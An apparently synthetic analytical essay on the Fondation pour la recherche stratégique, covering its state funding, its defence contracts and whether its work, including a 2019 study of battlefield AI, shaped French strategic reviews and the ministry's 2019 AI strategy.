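# The influence of the Fondation pour la recherche stratégique on French and European defence AI policy

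## What the FRS is and how its influence can be tested

The Fondation pour la recherche stratégique (FRS) is a French foundation that studies defence and security, partly under contract to the state. Its offices are in Levallois-Perret, just outside Paris. Its researchers write about subjects including nuclear proliferation, terrorism, cyberattacks, the arms industry and the military uses of artificial intelligence (AI). French ministries and public agencies pay for a large part of this work, and European institutions, foreign governments and companies pay for some of the rest.

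Pierre Joxe, then defence minister, launched the foundation in the winter of 1992–93. Its two predecessors were the Fondation pour les études de défense (FED) and a research centre on strategy and technology known as CREST. The merger and the present name probably came after the launch, because the ministry's statements of the time mention only the FED, although the usual account is that Joxe merged the two at the outset. The foundation has been "of public utility" since a decree of 26 February 1993. On Think Tanks' directory entry, *Fondation pour la recherche stratégique*, gives the same date. The government grants that status by decree after consulting the Conseil d'État, its legal adviser and France's highest administrative court, as Service-Public's *Foundation recognized as being in the public interest (FRUP)* explains.

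Joxe's reasons concerned dependence on the state. He was dissolving an older foundation, the FEDN, and in January 1993 his predecessor, Jean-Pierre Chevènement, asked him to justify the decision. In its reply, published in the Assemblée nationale's *FEDN*, the ministry conceded that the old body had been funded entirely by the defence ministry. The defence minister had named half its board and other ministries the other half. Its last president had called it "une fausse fondation", a sham foundation. The new one would have capital that donors could not take back, a board of founders, officials and outside experts, and a president elected by the board.

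### People and money

Xavier Pasco has directed the FRS since October 2016, and Bruno Racine chairs its board. On Think Tanks put the staff at 32 in early 2025. A profile on the International Astronautical Federation's site, *Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique*, lists 71 researchers, but only 26 of them are permanent.

Fabien Gouttefarde's 2020 opinion on the defence budget for the National Assembly, *Environnement et prospective de la politique de défense*, put the defence ministry's share of the FRS's income at 50 per cent. Other public bodies also contribute. In 2016 the FRS reportedly had resources of €3.68 million, with ministries supplying 64 per cent of its research funding and public agencies another 10 per cent.

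The 2024 accounts of the Fondation pour la recherche stratégique list grants of €1,225,000 from the defence ministry and €363,100 from the prime minister's services and the foreign and interior ministries. Taiwan's representative office in Paris gave €150,000, and Korean and Japanese bodies together gave about €99,000. The French state therefore supplied about 86 per cent of the grants, a figure that excludes income from contracts. The foundation lost €220,185 that year, ten times its loss the year before.

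The Institut français des relations internationales (IFRI) is a private institute that covers all of international affairs. The Institut de recherche stratégique de l'École militaire (IRSEM) is the defence ministry's own research institute. The ministry's directorate for international relations and strategy (DGRIS) oversees IRSEM, buys studies from the FRS and IFRI, and steers the ministry's foresight work. Its director told an Assemblée nationale committee that DGRIS answers directly to the minister and had 227 posts in 2022.

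### How a commissioned study works

Studies start inside the Ministère des Armées. Each summer, a committee of the ministry's services asks all of them what they want to know, then agrees a programme for the following year. In its list for 2022, the ministry named a service beside each title, such as the naval staff for a study of drone swarms and DGRIS for an observatory of air and missile defence. So the client chooses the subject, at least formally. Researchers may well suggest subjects informally, but that would leave no public trace.

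The size of the subject decides the kind of contract. Gouttefarde describes four. A consultancy costs less than €8,000 and needs no call for tender. A "prospective and strategic study" costs about €40,000. Framework contracts run for three or four years at €300,000 to €500,000 a year. The think tanks' favourite is the observatory, a contract over several years under which an institute keeps a team at the ministry's disposal to write notes, organise conferences and put officials in touch with people worth knowing. (Gouttefarde gives an average of €50,000 for an observatory, which is hard to square with his own total of €1.7 million for six of them in 2019.)

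For any contract larger than a consultancy, the ministry's purchasing office publishes a call for tenders in BOAMP, the official bulletin of public contracts. BOAMP's *Avis de marché* (2025) for an observatory of deterrence, published that December, is typical. Institutes then submit bids. In the recent contracts whose scoring is public, the office gives 70 per cent of the marks for quality and 30 per cent for price.

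The contract for an observatory of multilateralism in the Indo-Pacific, which the FRS won in February 2026 against one other bidder, has typical terms. According to the award notice, BOAMP's *Avis d'attribution de marché* (2026), it lasts twelve months and renews automatically twice unless the ministry objects. It covers a fixed package of work, plus further work that the ministry orders as needed, up to €630,000 over the three years. The ministry may also buy similar services from the FRS later without a new competition.

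The FRS often faces little competition for public contracts. It led a joint bid with IFRI that was the only one for an observatory of future conflicts. The ministry signed that contract, worth up to €1.125 million, in December 2024 (BOAMP, *Avis d'attribution de marché*, 2025). In spring 2026, the FRS was again the only candidate when it won a €38,680 contract to study how France should position itself between American and Chinese drives for self-sufficiency (BOAMP, *Avis d'attribution de marché*, 2026).

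Still, the FRS has no monopoly on such contracts. In July 2025 the Institut FMES, a smaller centre in Toulon, was chosen from four bidders to run the "Armée de Terre 2040" observatory, according to another BOAMP *Avis d'attribution de marché* (2025). Judging by its title, this observatory succeeds "Armée de Terre 2035", for which the FRS and the firm Eurocrise wrote about AI on the battlefield. BOAMP does not list the losing bidders, so it is unclear whether the FRS bid.

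Delivery can be quick once a contract is running. The cover of the earlier AI study, *Impacts de l'intelligence artificielle dans le champ de bataille* (Mazzuchi, Lassalle and Jay Mourtont, 2019), gives the dates. The ministry notified the contract in October 2017 and held the opening meeting for its second phase on 3 October 2018. The study, the second note of that phase, is dated 9 January 2019, just over three months after that meeting.

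A study's results belong to the ministry service that commissioned it. The institute may also publish them unless the content is sensitive, and Gouttefarde adds that most finished studies are posted on the DGRIS website. He does not say who decides what is sensitive, but the ministry's view probably prevails, since it owns the work and will be buying more of it.

### Programme 144

Most of the money for these studies comes from programme 144 of the defence budget, "Environment and foresight of defence policy". Despite its name, the programme also pays for the foreign intelligence service and early-stage weapons research. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées* (2025), General Éric Peltier, then acting head of DGRIS, told deputies in October 2025 that the 2026 budget bill gave the programme €2.754 billion in new commitments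 and €2.294 billion in payments. Strategic research gets €10.6 million of the commitments and €10.05 million, or less than half a per cent, of the payments.

Peltier split that sum into four parts. Outsourced studies receive €6.8 million, and their priority fields include AI, quantum technology, drones, space, the seabed, cyberdefence and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical threats. Another €2.4 million goes to support for university research, €0.43 million to IRSEM and €0.37 million to grants for strategic research. He gave no figure for AI studies alone or for any single institute. Actual spending has been a little lower. Theatrum Belli's *Fonction anticipation stratégique et prospective des Armées*, a summary of a report by the national audit court, puts spending on strategic analysis in 2024 at no more than €9.1 million.

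The FRS is a large supplier in this small market. In 2019 DGRIS awarded it three observatory contracts worth €934,929, plus a framework contract of €513,324 shared with IFRI, out of roughly €4.9 million for all suppliers. The defence ministry's grant to the FRS in 2024 was more than three times the total that Peltier gave for research grants in 2026. The years differ, but the gap suggests that most of the grant comes from another line of the ministry's budget, or that the FRS's accountants count as grants some payments that DGRIS would call contracts.

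### Four tests of influence

Access means being consulted, commissioned or given a seat when officials prepare a policy. Influence is a change in a policy that would probably not have happened without the think tank's work. Four questions help to tell them apart:

1. Did FRS people sit on the body that drafted the policy, or testify to it?
2. Did the state receive an FRS study on the subject before officials wrote the policy?
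3. Did the drafters cite the study, or repeat something distinctive in it?
4. Could the drafters and the FRS both have drawn on a common source?

A yes to either of the first two questions shows only that the FRS had access. Drafting committees hear many people. Some change a drafter's mind, some confirm what the drafters already thought, and others are heard politely but have no effect. A study that arrived in time may also have gone unread. And because the ministry chooses the subjects, a study of military AI is evidence that somebody there was already interested in the topic. The FRS may have influenced the ministry's conclusions, but it would be odd to credit it with raising the subject.

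Influence could start to show when a policy document cites FRS work or repeats a distinctive point from it. Many people have independently argued that AI will speed up command decisions, or that a human should stay responsible for the use of force, so repeating these points is weak evidence of FRS influence. An unusual way of dividing up the subject, a specific recommendation or an odd figure would be better evidence. A copied mistake would be the best evidence, and editors of old manuscripts use such mistakes to work out which scribe copied from which.

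Even a close match between two texts can mislead if both draw on the same source. According to Gouttefarde, the armed forces staff's group for strategic anticipation uses analyses from DGRIS, the foreign ministry, military intelligence and the procurement agency, as well as French and foreign journals and think tanks. An idea can reach a drafter by five or six routes at once, and FRS researchers read the same journals and talk to the same officers. A match is weak evidence of FRS influence if the idea was already in print elsewhere before the FRS wrote about it.

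A policy that contains no trace of the FRS may still have been influenced by it. The relevant study may be restricted, or the idea may have gone into a classified paper. Gouttefarde states that commissioned studies contribute to both public and classified documents, including the 2017 Strategic Review, which prepared the military budget law for 2019–2025. He does not link any particular study or institute to the Review.

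Drafters of public texts also leave out or soften sensitive points. Arnaud Danjean, who chaired the committee behind that review, told Gouttefarde there were many meetings about whether and how to raise certain subjects, since rivals would read the result. The committee used diplomatic wording to keep the text in line with France's official positions abroad. A blunt FRS argument could therefore have persuaded the committee without appearing in the published text.

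Silence about the FRS does not rule out its influence, but it is not evidence of influence either. A claim that the FRS changed a policy still needs support, such as a match in the texts or a drafter's own account.

### The dispute over independence

A think tank that depends on state contracts may tend to tell the state what it already believes. Defence ministry officials raised a similar concern in 1993, when they wrote that the old foundation's close dependence on the administration had perhaps given it an official image and held it back. A later official report, hosted on the government's public information site Vie publique, proposed reducing research institutes' dependence on the state through tax reform that would encourage private endowments. But it also proposed moving part of the FRS into the IHEDN, a state institute for defence education, which would have brought that part closer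 to the government.

Named critics of the FRS's funding are hard to find. The essayist Hadrien Desuin has called its orientation neoconservative, but that is a criticism of its opinions, which need not depend on who funds it. No public evidence has surfaced that the ministry made the FRS change a finding on AI.

The criticism can still hold without censorship, because the ministry sets the subjects, scores the bids and can let an observatory lapse after a year. For grants, DGRIS's *Guide de la campagne de subvention 2026* openly lists relevance to the directorate's own strategic priorities among the selection criteria. Researchers whose jobs depend on renewals will notice which kinds of conclusion are well received.

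The FRS presents itself as independent. The IAF profile, whose wording the FRS appears to have supplied, describes it as the only major independent French think tank working exclusively on defence and security. The way the foundation works is better evidence of independence than this claim. It had €6.06 million of its own funds at the end of 2024, and it has other clients in Brussels and in industry. Its permanent researchers have open-ended contracts, so one unwelcome study need not lead to anyone losing their job. State funding also need not give the state control over what is published. The ministry funds IRSEM entirely, yet according to Gouttefarde it sees IRSEM's research only when everyone else does.

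This seems a good answer to the crude charge that the ministry dictates conclusions, but a weaker one to the subtler charge that the FRS depends on the ministry. The FRS's own funds would cover less than two years of activity at the 2016 level, and about €4 million of them is statutory capital. The multi-year observatories that let it keep its researchers also tie it to DGRIS.

The FRS's dependence on the ministry makes its influence harder to judge. When a French strategy resembles an FRS study, the researchers may simply have picked up the ministry's thinking and restated it. The most convincing evidence of influence would therefore be an FRS study that argued against the ministry's position on military AI and whose view the ministry later adopted.

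## Who was consulted on the strategic reviews of 2017, 2022 and 2025

In a strategic review, the French government sets out the threats it expects and what its armed forces should be able to do about them. It produced reviews in 2017 and 2022 and updated the second in 2025. It used the 2017 and 2022 reviews to prepare military budget laws, which set spending for several years, so outsiders had good reason to want to be consulted.

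The FRS clearly had access in 2017. The 2022 and 2025 reviews have no annex listing the people consulted, so the evidence of FRS access is much weaker for those years.

### The 2017 committee

Emmanuel Macron wanted a new military budget law within about a year of his election. The traditional white paper would have used up most of that year, so he ordered a shorter review. According to Buffotot (2018), in *La Revue stratégique de défense et de sécurité nationale 2017*, Macron signed the order on 28 June, the committee started work in early July and met every Thursday, and the defence minister, Florence Parly, presented the result on 11 October. The committee had 18 members, compared with 35 for the 2008 white paper and 45 for the 2013 one.

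The annexes to the French government's *Revue stratégique de défense et de sécurité nationale* (2017) name all the members of the review committee. Danjean, a member of the European Parliament, was its chairman, and Philippe Errera, the head of DGRIS, was its secretary general. Ten members represented ministries and the armed forces. The six outsiders were Racine of the FRS, IFRI's director Thomas Gomart, a university professor, an ambassador, the head of the defence industry's council and the strategy director of the atomic energy commission.

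The committee also heard twelve people, including François Heisbourg, special adviser to the president of the FRS, and Bruno Tertrais, its deputy director. The other ten included intelligence chiefs, a general, the German ambassador, a former foreign minister and the president of the rocket maker ArianeGroup, but nobody from IFRI, IRSEM or any other think tank. Excluding alternates, thirty people sat on the committee or testified to it. Three came from the FRS, one from IFRI and none from IRSEM.

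That count leaves out the people Danjean met, about fifty in Paris and about sixty in Berlin, Brussels, London and Washington. It also leaves out the participants in two seminars at the École militaire that the committee drew on in late August, one with some fifty young researchers and the other with 52 more senior participants. The annexes name none of these people, who may well have included researchers from IFRI and IRSEM and more from the FRS.

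Work from the FRS, IFRI or IRSEM could also have reached the committee through DGRIS officials. Besides Errera's post, DGRIS held a full seat, which went to Guillaume Schlumberger, its director for defence strategy, foresight and counter-proliferation, with Étienne de Durand as his alternate.

### Careers between think tanks and the ministry

The annexes list the posts people held in 2017 but not their earlier careers, so they do not show whether a ministry official had once worked at a think tank.

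Having worked at a think tank would matter a little. A former researcher knows whom to call, and probably reads old colleagues' papers sooner and trusts them more. But once in the ministry he answers to the minister, and he may have been hired because he already agreed with the ministry's policy. Officials who leave for think tanks can also bring the ministry's ideas with them. Such a career is therefore evidence of access at most, unless an unusual idea from the official's time at the think tank appears in the review.

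The clearest link between the reviews is a career state official, Nicolas Roche. He represented the foreign ministry on the 2017 committee, and by the summer of 2025 he was running the update. He told deputies that year that he had taken part in practically every white paper and review since 2008. If the same idea appears in several reviews, an official like Roche may have carried it from one to the next.

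### Who wrote the 2017 text

Colonel François-Marie Gougeon coordinated ten drafters who helped the committee with its writing. Seven held ranks in the armed forces or the state's corps of armament engineers. The annexes give no employer for the other three, and list none of the ten as coming from a think tank.

The drafters may not have had the final say either. According to Buffotot, committee members disagreed with one another and, above all, with the Élysée, the president's office. Another team reportedly corrected at night what the committee had written during the day. He gives no source for this and puts it in the conditional, so it may be gossip. If it is true, Racine or Gomart could have won an argument in the committee and had the result reversed overnight.

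### AI in the 2017 text

At least five of the review's 321 numbered paragraphs mention AI. The section on technological disruption predicts that AI will play a central role in defence systems and add significantly to operational superiority, but will also bring new risks, which it does not specify (paragraph 82). Paragraphs 229 and 232 only list AI, alongside robotics and new materials, among the emerging technologies that France should explore and consider when choosing what to develop with partners.

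The other two paragraphs concern intelligence. In paragraph 289, the review promised a particular effort on software that helps analysts cope with growing volumes of data. In paragraph 256, it called mastery of AI "un enjeu de souveraineté" (a matter of sovereignty) in a fast-moving industry that foreign companies dominated. The ministry reused this claim in its 2019 AI strategy.

In paragraph 257, the French government credits think tanks and university research centres with helping the state to know about, anticipate and analyse crises, and asks for closer ties between defence and research. This does not show that a think tank influenced the preceding paragraph, because paragraph 257 names no institute and is about crises, not technology. The two paragraphs are next to each other because both belong to the chapter on "knowledge and anticipation", which covers subjects ranging from espionage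 to open sources.

The sovereignty argument need not have come from a think tank, because the review uses the same reasoning elsewhere. Paragraph 223 makes France's freedom to act in cyberspace depend on mastering the technology, equipment and data involved. Paragraph 226 sorts defence systems into four classes, from those France should build alone to those it can buy on the market. It puts emerging technologies in the first class by default, at least until France understands them well enough to decide about cooperation. Applying either rule to AI would have led to something like paragraph 256.

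For this reason, an FRS paper from before October 2017 that called AI a matter of sovereignty would be weak evidence of influence on the review. The paper would need to share a more specific idea with the review, such as the link between sovereignty and the sifting of intelligence data. The FRS's study of AI on the battlefield came too late to count as evidence, since its contract dates from the month the review came out.

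Other people who spoke to the committee were closer to the subject. It heard Henri Verdier, who ran the state's digital systems, and the heads of the foreign and domestic intelligence services, whose analysts had the data problem that paragraph 256 describes. The head of the defence procurement agency was a full member of the committee. Nothing public shows that any of them supplied the passage, but they are at least as likely a source as the three men from the FRS.

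### Why the FRS's seat proves little about AI

Tertrais, Heisbourg and Racine were not obvious people to consult about machine learning. Tertrais specialises in nuclear deterrence, Heisbourg writes about strategy in general, and Racine took part as chairman of a board.

The review covers jihadism, Russia, North Korea, the Sahel, satellites, shipbuilding, army recruitment and much else in about a hundred pages. With so many subjects, one meeting a week and three and a half months to finish, the committee would mostly have asked a nuclear specialist about nuclear weapons. Even on that subject, it had limited room, because Macron had kept decisions about deterrence for himself. If the FRS's testimony changed anything, it more likely changed the pages on the growing number of nuclear powers than a sentence about AI and intelligence data.

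Even as a generalist, Racine could have given the committee a paper by any researcher at the FRS. He may have done so, but his seat on the committee shows only that he had the opportunity.

### The 2022 review

Macron unveiled the National Strategic Review on 9 November 2022, according to European Security & Defence's *France Adopts New National Strategic Review*. The general secretariat for defence and national security (SGDSN), a service of the prime minister that coordinates policy between ministries, led the drafting. Its head at the time, Stéphane Bouillon, told the Assemblée nationale so in 2023. Roche later gave deputies a slightly different account, describing both the 2017 and 2022 reviews as texts that a single ministry wrote quickly, with limited consultation (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 16*, 2025). That description fits the 2017 review better than the 2022 one, but he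 was probably simplifying.

It is hard to say who was consulted on the French government's *Revue nationale stratégique 2022*, because it ends with a list of acronyms and not, as the 2017 text did, with lists of members, witnesses and drafters. The FRS may have been consulted as much as in 2017, or not at all. The timetable is also unclear. The text opens with Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, so the drafters had at most eight and a half months to respond to the war.

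AI almost disappeared from the 2022 review, which has ten strategic objectives, including one on resilience to cyberattacks but none on AI. Bouillon himself said in February 2025 that the document mentioned AI only twice and did not develop the subject, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2025). Jean-Michel Jacques, the chairman of the defence committee, made the same point a month later to Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI and digital affairs. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 55* (2025), she replied that the government had not waited for the review, as it had adopted a national AI strategy in 2018 and invested €2.5 billion. She added that generative AI had taken off since the review. ChatGPT came out three weeks after it.

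This drop counts against the view that the FRS put AI into the reviews. By 2022 the FRS had delivered its study to the army, and the ministry had an AI strategy. If FRS researchers were urging the drafters to cover AI, they had little success. The drafters may have felt that the 2019 strategy already covered it, and they also had to address a war in Europe.

### The 2025 update

On 20 January 2025, Macron asked the SGDSN to update the review by May. Bouillon told deputies that his service was chosen because it employed diplomats, officers, armament engineers and prefects and worked "vite et bien" (fast and well). He planned to collect contributions from mid-March, spend a month reconciling them and submit a draft at the end of April. Some deputies wanted a full white paper instead, but he replied that one could not be ready before the autumn.

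In the end, the work took almost six months. Roche replaced Bouillon in March, and the government published the update on 14 July. Roche said the SGDSN's job was to coordinate the work, not to write the whole text.

Roche also said that officials showed a draft to members of parliament, who kept it from leaking. Officials consulted the associations of mayors, departments and regions, large industrial firms, the British and German governments, and defence and security experts from think tanks. Roche did not name the experts or their institutes. Bouillon had spoken earlier of involving "une partie des think tanks" (some of the think tanks). The FRS sells so much work to the defence ministry that it would be surprising if officials had not consulted it, but there is no public evidence that they did.

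IFRI's access is easier to see. The deputies' defence committee held its own hearings to prepare its contribution to the update, and the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 47* (2025) shows that the committee heard Gomart on 12 March. The hearing gave IFRI direct access to parliament but only indirect access to the people drafting the update.

AI is much more prominent in the French government's *Revue nationale stratégique 2025* (2025) than before. In his foreword, Macron names it first in a technological revolution that also includes electronic warfare, space and quantum technology. The update also adds an eleventh objective, on academic, scientific and technological excellence to serve French and European sovereignty. Roche told deputies that officials had deliberately limited this objective to quantum technology, AI, space, and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical threats.

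In February, Bouillon was still talking about changing the contents of the existing ten objectives, but by July there were eleven. The new objective therefore probably took shape while officials were consulting people, including think tanks. If the FRS influenced the AI content of any of the three reviews, the eleventh objective is the most likely place.

But many others were asking for the same thing. In February, the deputy Geneviève Darrieussecq asked Bouillon how the update would deal with AI, and he agreed that the subject had become central. Jacques said in March that the update would no doubt be an opportunity to fill the gap. France had just hosted an international summit on AI, and the defence ministry now had its own AI agency. With so many people inside the state already convinced, AI would probably have become a higher priority without any think tank's help. Roche played down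 the change, saying that officials had not discovered the importance of AI in 2025 and had only raised science and technology to the same rank as the other objectives.

It would be better to trace the choice of the four fields. Grouping chemical and biological threats with AI and quantum technology is unusual, so an earlier FRS paper that did the same would be worth taking seriously as a sign of influence. Three months after the update, Peltier listed all four among the priority fields for outsourced studies, which suggests that influence ran from the ministry to the think tanks, though the ministry may simply have had the same priorities all along. Either way, think tanks that want its contracts now have a reason to work on the subjects in the review.

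## The 2019 defence AI strategy beside an FRS study for the army

The defence ministry's AI strategy of September 2019 is a better test of the FRS's influence than the three strategic reviews, because it is entirely about AI, while the reviews contain so little on the subject that FRS ideas would have had few places to appear. Eight months earlier, the FRS and Eurocrise had finished a 42-page study for the French army on AI on the battlefield. Both texts are public and cover many of the same topics.

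### The FRS study

Nicolas Mazzuchi, Bruno Lassalle and Jonathan Jay Mourtont wrote the study, the Army 2035 note, to work out how AI could change the army by 2035. They used the army's list of eight "factors of operational superiority", the qualities it thinks win battles: understanding, cooperation, agility, mass, endurance, moral strength, influence and command. They rated how much AI would help each factor on a scale of one to three plus signs. Only understanding got three, because software could sort images and intercepted signals before an analyst looks at them. Agility, moral strength and command got one each.

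The FRS study also examined whether the army had needs that the navy and air force did not. The army clearly did for mass, which includes robots and drone swarms fighting beside soldiers, and for endurance, which covers supply and repair. For most of the other factors, its needs were much the same as theirs. The study concluded that the army should share a data platform with the other services.

The rest of the note covers doctrine, organisation, personnel, training, support and equipment. Its proposals include an AI office close to the army's chief of staff and a three-level certificate in "mechatronics" for non-commissioned officers, modelled on the navy's technical certificates. It also recommends a pay scale for civilian experts that does not depend on how many people they manage.

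For weapons, the FRS study borrowed three degrees of human control from the US Defense Department. With a human *in* the loop, the machine finds and tracks targets, but nothing important happens until a person acts. With a human *on* the loop, the machine does more of the routine work, including picking out targets, while a person supervises and still approves lethal force. With a human *out of* the loop, the machine makes every decision once someone has switched it on, including whether to fire. According to the study, no armed force had an out-of-the-loop system in service, although the American Aegis missile defence system has a fully autonomous mode that crews never use in operations. The study called for army doctrine to set how much autonomy was acceptable for each type of mission. For example, robots might clear bombs or mark out contaminated ground on their own.

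The FRS study's main warning was about data, which it treated as more important than algorithms. An AI system learns from examples, and the army's most useful ones come from its operations, personnel and doctrine and are often classified. An army short of both usable data and specialists would have to hand sensitive material to contractors and depend on them to keep its systems running.

An annex describes three versions of 2035, without saying how likely each one is:

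- **Civilian technology leads.** The army adapts commercial products, AI stays mostly in headquarters, and specialists leave after two to six years.
- **France embraces military AI.** Alarmed by American, Chinese and Russian progress, French leaders make it their top priority. The army trains its own experts and keeps its data, but terrorist groups learn to fool its systems.
- **Fear of military AI wins.** Silicon Valley leaders, allied with religious and union leaders, turn the United States against it. Washington then gets NATO and the UN to ban many uses, and the French army has to rely on civilian firms, including American data giants.

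In the study's annex, the army that embraces AI has also created the kinds of training and contracts the study recommends, so the annex also serves as an argument for those proposals.

### The ministry's strategy

The Ministère des Armées' *Rapport de la Task Force IA* (2019) sets out seven priority areas: decision support, collaborative combat (in which units share data as they fight), cyberdefence and influence, logistics and maintenance, intelligence, robotics and autonomy, and administration and health.

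The ministry promised an ethics committee by the end of 2019. The committee would include outsiders, could choose its own subjects and would normally publish its opinions. A coordination cell of about ten people, inside the new defence innovation agency, would steer the work on AI. The ministry estimated that it would need about 80 AI specialists in 2020 and 200 in 2023, of whom 130 would work for the procurement agency, the DGA.

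The ministry also refused to develop "fully autonomous" systems, which it defined narrowly as systems that escape human control entirely, in both the definition and execution of their mission. A weapon that chose its own targets within limits set by an officer might therefore be allowed, although many people would call it a lethal autonomous weapon system. The ministry opposed a preventive ban on such weapons, arguing that they did not yet exist and that a ban would not resolve the legal and ethical problems.

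The ministry planned to spend more than €700 million on AI between 2019 and 2025, or a little over €100 million a year, on equipment and "upstream studies", the research that prepares future weapons programmes. Elsewhere it promised nearly €430 million for upstream studies over the same years. This appears to be part of the €700 million, which would leave at least €270 million for equipment.

### Whether the note could have arrived in time

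The FRS note could have influenced the strategy, but there was little time for it to do so. The strategy mentions an upgrade of the Rafale fighter that France ordered in early 2019, so the ministry was still working on the text after 9 January, the date on the note. But the newest dated source in the strategy's footnotes is a list of AI terms that the official gazette published on 9 December 2018, which suggests that the drafters had done most of their reading by then.

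The ministry may have settled the strategy's main ideas by the spring. *Consultation « Futurium » sur l'intelligence artificielle de la Commission européenne* (Autorités françaises, 2019), the French government's reply to a European Commission consultation, quotes a speech on AI and defence that Parly gave on 5 April. The strategy does not list the members of the ministry's Task Force, so it is unclear whether anyone from the FRS sat on it or spoke to it.

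### Comparing the two texts

| Point | Army 2035 note | 2019 AI strategy | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical grid | Doctrine, organisation, personnel, training, support, equipment | The same six headings | Full, but standard |
| Data | Usable training data is scarce; the forces must manage it themselves | A data policy for the whole ministry | Close, but common |
| Specialists | New certificate for soldiers, flexible pay for civilians | About 200 specialists by 2023, mostly at the DGA | Same problem, different remedies |
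| Maintenance | Predict failures in each vehicle instead of servicing whole fleets | The same | Close, but common |
| Human control | In, on or out of the loop | Commanders stay responsible; no fully autonomous systems | Broad agreement, different terms |
| Jamming | Autonomy keeps machines working when radio links fail | The same | Close, but common |
| Influence operations | Adapt tools from targeted marketing | Draw on marketing techniques | Close and fairly specific |
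| Cheap technology | Gives armed groups a temporary local advantage | Helps weaker actors catch up with stronger ones | Close |
| Laws of war | The duty to spare civilians is a reason to limit AI | AI can help soldiers to spare civilians | Opposed |
| Organisation | An office near the army's chief of staff | A cell in the defence innovation agency | None |
| Ethics committee | No proposal | Due by the end of 2019 | None |
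| Human-level AI | 80 to 120 years away | Distant or barely credible | None |

The six headings are no evidence of FRS influence, since the ministry describes them as a definition common to the armed forces. The other broad matches are weak evidence, because people inside the state had already made the same points in 2018.

Many of those points are in the report of a government mission led by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament. The prime minister, Édouard Philippe, commissioned it in September 2017. Villani, Schoenauer and colleagues (2018) published *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle* the following March, ten months before the FRS note, with a short chapter on defence and security. They asked for well-labelled data and teams of AI specialists, and described uses in data analysis, cyberdefence, command, collaborative combat, mine clearance, logistics and maintenance.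 Apart from influence operations, these uses cover six of the ministry's seven priority areas.

Other points the two documents share have equally ordinary origins. In April 2018 the ministry's digital directorate had published a strategy that stressed data. In a joint paper for UN talks that August, France and Germany had said human control should mean that commanders understand a weapon, can communicate with it, keep it subordinate to them and control the final decision to use lethal force. On maintenance, Mazzuchi and colleagues themselves pointed out that Boeing and other companies were already working on predicting failures.

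Both texts also describe AI as an attempt to understand and reproduce human thinking. But the ministry took its definition from the official gazette, and the wording in the FRS note is very close to that of Villani and colleagues, whose report the FRS authors cite elsewhere. The think tank therefore probably took this idea from the state.

If the FRS influenced the strategy, it most likely did so on influence operations and cheap technology. Mazzuchi and colleagues suggested that the army could adapt targeted-advertising software to write messages for local populations and identify their leaders. In the strategy, the ministry expected its work on digital influence to benefit from civilian marketing. The defence chapter by Villani and colleagues does not make this point, but influence was already one of the army's eight factors. The Cambridge Analytica scandal of March 2018 had also made the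 link between marketing data and political persuasion widely known.

On cheap technology, both texts even use the same French word, *niveler* (to level), for AI's effect on the balance between strong and weak. Yet the Islamic State had already armed commercial drones in Syria and Iraq, an example the FRS study also gives, so officers had little need of a study to learn of the danger. Neither match is distinctive enough to show influence.

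The differences are more informative. The study's proposals for a mechatronics certificate, an office near the chief of staff and a new pay scale were specific enough to be easy to recognise, but none of them is in the strategy. The three degrees of human control are missing too. On the laws of war, the ministry came close to contradicting the FRS study, which treated the difficulty of telling fighters from civilians as a reason to limit the army's use of AI, whereas the ministry argued that well-controlled AI would make that distinction easier.

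The army, which had commissioned the note, may still have acted on the proposal separately. A certificate for army sergeants was a matter for the army and might never have interested a task force working for the whole ministry.

### What the drafters cited and what they did not copy

In the strategy, the ministry twice quoted paragraph 256 of the 2017 Strategic Review, on AI and sovereignty. It cited Villani and colleagues on the need to certify AI systems, and a study by the consulting firm Roland Berger for the claim that French AI research is often considered the best in Europe. The strategy does not mention the FRS, IFRI or IRSEM, even in its annexes or its long glossary of acronyms, which does list DGRIS. This does not prove that they had no influence, because the strategy has few footnotes, but the ministry was willing to cite outside work.

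The FRS note contains two mistakes that the drafters might have copied. In one, Mazzuchi and colleagues described "supervised" learning as a system of rewards and punishments. That is reinforcement learning; in supervised learning, the machine learns from examples that people have labelled. The ministry's technical annex does not repeat this mistake.

The other mistake concerns general AI, machines that could match or surpass people across many kinds of task. Mazzuchi and colleagues wrote that studies put it about 80 to 120 years away, and cited a survey of machine-learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). But the researchers in that survey gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task within 45 years. The figure of about 120 years was their answer to a different question about when machines would automate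 all human jobs. The 80 is harder to explain, though North American respondents gave 74 years for the question about tasks. When Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023, the 50 per cent date for that question had moved from about 2061 to 2047.

The ministry wrote that many experts considered human-like intelligence a distant or even barely credible prospect, citing Villani and colleagues. It did not use the figure of 80 to 120 years. If the ministry consulted the FRS note when drafting the strategy, it preferred the Villani report on this point.

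### The state engineers

AI policy may have come mainly from the state's own engineers. The only member of Villani's mission from the defence ministry was Bertrand Rondepierre, an armaments engineer who had worked at the DGA since 2015 and designed defence AI projects. The report does not name the author of each chapter, but he was the obvious person to draft the defence chapter.

The mission consulted other people from the DGA and the army staff. Its published list of several hundred people heard includes two from IRSEM and one from IFRI, but nobody identified as from the FRS. The nearest link is Olivier Kempf, whom the mission heard as a member of the army staff and who had written a book on cyberconflict with Mazzuchi and another author in 2015. This is weak evidence that Mazzuchi's ideas reached the mission.

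The 2019 strategy fits the engineering explanation well. Its annexes compare types of computer chip and families of algorithm in more detail than most strategists would want. The DGA was to get almost two-thirds of the new specialists, and its head would chair the committee that set the main direction. The shared data platform, ARTEMIS, was already a DGA project when Villani and colleagues mentioned it, and the FRS study later recommended building on it. The government told the European Commission that the Task Force's report followed the Villani report, but did not say how much the Task Force took from Villani.

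DGRIS or the military staffs seem more likely than engineers to have written the strategy's passages on American and Chinese power and on which countries France should work with. An FRS idea could have entered those passages through another study or a conversation, but it is unlikely to have come from the Army 2035 note, which contains very little about choosing partners.

### AI policy since 2019

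In February 2024 the ministry hired Rondepierre to run its AI policy, and on 1 May it created an agency, AMIAD, for him to lead. The Assemblée nationale's record of his hearing on 29 January 2025 describes the agency's first months. AMIAD answers to the minister. It had absorbed about fifty experts from existing teams and had 105 staff at the start of 2025, with a target of 300 experts by 2026. It had delivered a chatbot for the ministry and was working with the army on defence against drones. The ministry had also ordered a classified supercomputer for AI, due to start operating at the end of 2025.

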